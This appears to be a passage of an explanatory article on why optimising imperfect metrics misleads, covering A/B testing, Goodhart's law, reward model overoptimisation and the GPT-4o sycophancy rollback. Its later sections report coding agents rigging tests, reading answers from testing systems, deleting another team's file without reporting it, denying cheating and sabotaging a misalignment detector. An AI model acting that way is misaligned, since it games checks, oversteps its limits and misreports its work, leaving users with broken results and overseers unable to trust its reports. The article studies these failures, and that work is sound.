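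Recommendation systems have a related problem even before launch, because their logs contain clicks only on items the old system showed. If a bookshop never recommended a certain novel, its logs contain no clicks on that recommendation. A new model that ranks the novel first then gets no credit for it in an offline test, however many readers would like the book. Offline tests therefore tend to favour models that resemble the old one.

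After launch, a team may wait months to learn whether predictions were right. When someone books a hotel, Booking.com can predict whether they will write a review, but it finds out only after the stay. In the meantime, Bernardi and colleagues look at the distribution of a classifier's scores. Two clear groups of scores suggest that the model separates the two classes, while other shapes can reveal a fault early. This check can't show whether the model has put the right people in each group.

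### When the online measure is itself a stand-in

An online test is reliable only for the measure the company chose. If Booking.com had judged its similar-hotel model by clicks, the model would have come out ahead. Bookings are closer to what the company wants, but even they don't show whether guests enjoyed their stay.

Social networks have even more trouble measuring whether users benefit, because users don't buy anything that would show it. The networks often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. A reply counts as engagement whether the user wrote it out of interest or anger.

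*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well engagement matches what users want. The study compared the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking with those from a chronological timeline, and asked users about both. The ranking amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. An online test that counted only engagement could not have shown this.

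The researchers then considered ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are also only a proxy, since people may describe the tastes they would like to have. A company can combine surveys with engagement, but must still decide how much weight to give each. Chatbot developers face the same difficulty. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had passed its online tests.

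### Where online tests mislead

Companies can't test every model online. Wang, Gao and colleagues point out in *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* that search engines can test only a few ranking models online, so they use offline metrics to choose the candidates. Even these tests can need a great many visitors. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new model would raise this to 5.1%. The shop needs about 750,000 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

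A test needs far more visitors if the two models usually give the same answer. Suppose the new model changes what 15% of visitors see, and only those visitors' rate rises, from 5% to 5.1%. The rate over all visitors then rises to 5.015%, and the shop needs about 33 million visitors per group to detect that. If it counts only visitors for whom the two models disagree, it needs about 5 million visitors per group to include enough of them. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this design. When only some of a model's outputs change the page, they also suggest adding a third group for whom the site doesn't run the model, to measure how much harm any delay from running it does.

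An A/B test that is too small can be less reliable than a good offline estimate. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated 10,000 tests of two similar algorithms, A and B, where B was truly better. Comparing the two groups' averages picked the wrong algorithm in 27.49% of the tests, while an offline estimate using only data from A did so in 9.05%.

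The offline method gives each recorded result a new weight. If A recommends a film to a certain kind of user with a probability of 0.2 and B would do so with a probability of 0.4, each recorded click on that film counts double in the estimate for B. This makes the estimates noisier, but the choice between A and B depends only on the difference between them:

variance of the difference = variance of A's estimate + variance of B's estimate − 2 × covariance

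In an online test, each algorithm serves different visitors, so if B's group happens to include many keen buyers, only B's estimate rises. The estimates have zero covariance, so if each has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2. In the offline method, both estimates come from the same visitors, so a batch with many keen buyers raises both. If each estimate has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.6, their difference has a variance of 0.8.

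Konishi and colleagues use this idea to improve online tests. They introduce an imaginary algorithm between A and B and estimate the difference in two steps, with shared data in each. On video recommendation data, their method needed half as many test results as existing methods to make as few errors. It requires knowing how likely each algorithm is to make each recommendation, which a company can record only if its system chooses partly at random.

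A test can mislead when its two groups of users affect each other, and more data won't fix this. Say a town has 100 hotel rooms that always fill up, and each group normally books 50. A new model helps its users decide faster, so they book 60 and leave 40 for the others. The test shows a 50% lead, but if the site gives the model to everyone, it will still sell 100 rooms. To avoid this, the site can assign whole towns to one version or the other, though it will have far fewer towns to compare than users.

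### Staged release and holdout groups

A staged release limits the damage a bad model can do. Venue.cloud's *Scaling Experiments the Booking.com Way* recommends starting with 1% of traffic, then moving to 10%, 50% and 100% as confidence grows. The 1% stage can reveal a crash or a sharp fall in sales, but it usually has too little traffic to detect a modest loss.

Combining data from different stages of a rollout can reverse the result. Suppose a shop has a million visitors on weekdays and a million at the weekend. On weekdays, 6% of visitors buy with the old model and 6.6% with the new one. At the weekend, 2% buy with the old model and 2.2% with the new one. The shop gives the new model to 10% of visitors on weekdays and 50% at the weekend. Over the whole week, 2.9% of the new model's users buy, compared with 4.6% of the old model's, even though the new model did better on every day, because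 most of its users came at the weekend. The shop should compare the models within each stage.

Some effects appear only after the release is complete. Suppose a website shows more adverts and earns 2% more per visit, but the number of visits then falls by 0.5% each month. A two-week test would show almost the whole gain. After four months the gain would be gone, and after a year the site would earn about 4% less than before.

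A company can detect this with a long-term holdout group, a small random share of users who keep the old system for months. The group also helps check the total effect of many launches. Adding up the gains measured in tests usually overstates that effect, because companies tend to launch the changes that did best in tests, and some of those did well by luck.

Holdout groups have their own problems. A site that holds back 1% of its 10 million customers has a group of 100,000, too few to detect the rise from 5% to 5.1% in the earlier example. Venue.cloud advises setting a maximum length for tests because seasons and promotions change how people behave, but a holdout group has to run through those changes. The site must also keep the old system working. If it retrains that system on everyone's data, the holdout group will receive recommendations shaped by the new system, and the comparison will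 understate the difference between the two.

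## What happens when a model is optimised hard against an imperfect measure?

Higher offline scores did not reliably bring better business results at Booking.com, even though its teams were only making ordinary improvements. The gap between scores and results usually grows when a team searches much harder for a high score, whether by trying thousands of models and keeping the best or by letting a training procedure adjust one model millions of times. Such a search finds good models, but also the ones that the measure overrates most.

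This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people make it their target. For example, benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage developers to build models that guess. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit the modern version to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. This wording is too strong, because a measure can become a worse guide without becoming useless. How much worse it gets depends largely on what its errors are like.

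### Why the highest score overstates the value

Suppose a firm tests many versions of a model. Each version's score is its true value plus an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One version scores 4. It could have a true value of 4 and no error, but a true value of 2 and an error of 2 is much more likely, because a bell curve makes one very large number rarer than two fairly large ones. Since value and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so the version is worth about 2. In general, when both average zero:

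expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

With a more accurate test, whose error variance is 0.25, a version that scores 4 would be worth 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2 on average.

The table shows what happens when the firm tests more versions, with equal variances again, and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Versions tested | Average highest score | Average true value of that version | Gap |
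|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Searching harder widens the gap between the measured and true values, but it also raises the true value. A firm that expected 4.58 gets only 2.29, but its model is still much better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can never make harder optimisation harmful on average.

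Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. A bug in the test that occasionally produced absurdly high scores would give the errors heavy tails. In the next table, the true values are still normal, and the errors are either normal or drawn from a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

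| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a version that scores 20 is worth less than one that scores 4. A true value of even 5 is extremely rare, so a huge score most likely comes from an ordinary version with a huge error. This error also has three times the variance of the normal one, but that explains only part of the difference, because a version that scored 20 would still be worth 5 if a normal error had the same variance.

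### When the measure leaves something out

Measures can also fail because they omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Its example is a recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100.

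The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they optimise revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the service benefits, because it gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Past 5, continuing the trade does more harm than good, but the objective keeps rising, so the designers can't tell from it that they should stop, and they end up worse off than when they started.

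Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this happens with any objective that omits an attribute, whatever the optimisation algorithm. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total value eventually drops below any given level. The main conditions are that people want more of every attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, and that sufficiently extreme states of the world are impossible or undesirable. The optimisation must also continue indefinitely.

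These conditions don't always hold. A shop that speeds up its website to increase sales may also annoy its visitors less, without using extra resources. The theorem assumes there are no such side benefits, so the danger it describes may not arise in every project. But even an objective that includes every attribute people care about may not avoid that danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to such objectives and finds conditions under which some of them can still lead to catastrophic results.

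### Reward models

No formula can say how good a summary or a piece of advice is, and paying people to judge millions of answers during training would be too expensive. Developers of language models therefore collect a smaller number of human judgments and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

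probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 73%. Training with log loss adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to people's judgments.

The developers can then optimise a language model against the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each question and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

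Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against an imperfect measure before the results get worse. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

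For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed this formula:

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original language model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the results are:

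| Answers per question (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with β × log d in place of β × d.

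Normal, independent errors can't explain a fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may reward length itself, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, were less affected. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model didn't make the problem noticeably worse, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

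These experiments used GPT-3 models and took another network's score as the "true" reward, so they couldn't capture errors that human judges make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. The models they tested were too weak to do this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though another simple curve fitted them about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation. It remained less clear how the curve depends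 on the number of human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but found no explicit law for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

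OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

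The tests before launch gave the company little reason to stop:

- Offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In the online test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy.

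OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The online test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Part of the test therefore measured the same thing as the new training signal, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the update was good for users. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

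The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal may have mattered less than the combination of changes. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, real people supplied the feedback, and the feedback itself was the imperfect measure.

### Cheating on automatic checks

A computer can test a program by running it, without relying on people's opinions. Developers often train and evaluate coding models on unit tests, small checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. But passing the tests is only a proxy for working correctly. If the tests for a sorting program use only the list 3, 1, 2, a model can pass them all by writing a program that prints "1, 2, 3" whatever its input, which researchers call reward hacking.

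*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a small parser to writing an entire operating system. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables in one test and grouping rows in another, while a hidden test might do both in one query. An agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 percentage points.

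All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that need under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that need over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler, which is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

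Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to connect the features but fails will also have a gap, which may partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The result still matters to a customer, who gets a broken program in both cases, but it doesn't show how often models cheat.

Other studies measure cheating directly, and the rates they report vary widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of cases in which a model exploited a loophole ranged from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. The models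 solved 26.1% of the puzzles without cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because another AI model did the checking and may have missed some cases.

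The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

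The tracker also counts behaviour other than rigging tests. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The published rate is an average over scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%.

Still, cheating rates on the same scenarios ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so training a capable model doesn't inevitably make it cheat often. *EvilGenie* (2025) had already found a downward trend in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models, but cautions that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing. It also found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on its 145 unambiguous ones, though only nine were ambiguous. Clearer instructions may therefore prevent some cheating.

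### How the habit spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one task may cheat on others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

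Agents then received a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, so rejecting cheats gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

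Vaid changed what the agents had seen, not their training, so the experiments show how cheating spreads among models in use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat during training also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to build a tool for detecting misaligned behaviour, it produced a weakened one. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming.

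### Which remedies help?

The most common precaution is to limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from that point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early. It could keep the model from passing the point where true reward peaks, but it didn't lead to a higher true reward at any given KL divergence. They note that other training settings might give a different result.

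How well a limit on drift works also depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the original. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a bug that gives it a score of a million. Raising the probability of that answer to 1% increases the average score by about 10,000, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, compared with 1.40 for choosing the best of ten answers. So even a strict limit on drift would allow the model to exploit the bug.

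Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models, which appeared to be light-tailed. Their theory is much more encouraging in that case, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance, which limits the influence of extreme scores. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps the reward bounded.

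Combining several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the first example, where a version that scores 4 is worth 2, the firm could average four tests with independent errors. This would cut the error variance to a quarter, and a version with an average score of 4 would be worth 3.2. But if half of each test's error variance comes from a fault that all the tests share, the version is worth only about 2.5, and no number of extra tests can raise this above 2.7. Ratings from ten groups of users who all enjoy flattery share a fault of this kind. Adding a useful measure can also weaken the influence of a better one, as the GPT-4o update shows.

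Hidden tests, like those in *SpecBench*, can reveal a problem that visible tests miss, but they lose this advantage if a team uses them too often. A team that compares 1,000 versions on its hidden tests and keeps the winner is selecting for errors in those tests, as in the first table. A model may also behave differently when it expects to be tested. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, explicitly reasoned about what their grader would reward. Such a model might pass a test because it has recognised what the test rewards.

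Telling a model not to cheat takes less work. In Kouremetis' study, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight of the 22 models still cheated on puzzles they passed, and with four models the instructions backfired. Many models also switched from searching the web to probing the testing system. Strict prohibitions may do harm during training, since The Decoder reports that they made Anthropic's models more likely to sabotage and lie. Anthropic instead tried a prompt that explicitly allowed cheating during training, to keep the habit from spreading to other behaviour. This might work because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules, but it doesn't improve the answers.

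Developers can deal with the problem more directly by collecting new human comparisons of the model's current answers and retraining the reward model before it becomes too unreliable. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for the same total distance d, dividing the training into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the true reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

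Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from their own model. In the recommendation example, the designers could optimise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then change the objective or stop. This approach is sure to bring improvement only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react, wastes no resources and doesn't prevent people from intervening. They also consider systems that leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but designers would struggle to protect attributes they haven't listed.

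Human judgments can also be wrong. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. More judgments from the same viewpoint would not have corrected the mistake. OpenAI's testers, however, noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and the company has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the metrics are good.

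### Real gains from imperfect measures

Optimising imperfect measures has often worked very well. Reward models have helped train language models to summarise, answer questions and act as general assistants. The weather models described earlier beat physics-based forecasts after training on a score that leaves out the links between neighbouring towns. In *SpecBench*, the stronger models also passed more of the hidden tests, so their progress was not confined to the visible ones. Even Gao and colleagues' curves rise at first.

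The theory supports much of this. When errors are light-tailed, harder selection keeps improving real results, though by less than the score rises. Optimising an objective that omits some attributes can also do a lot of good while those attributes are still plentiful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where optimisation ends if nobody stops it, and a team can stop long before that.

The optimised score can't show when the true value starts to fall, so the team needs another way to tell when to stop. One way is to save the model at several stages of training and have people who played no part in the feedback compare each version's answers with the original model's. Suppose they prefer the new answers 55% of the time at the first stage, 64% at the second, 61% at the third and 48% at the fourth, while the reward model's score rises throughout. The team should then release the second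 version, or collect new feedback and continue training from that version.
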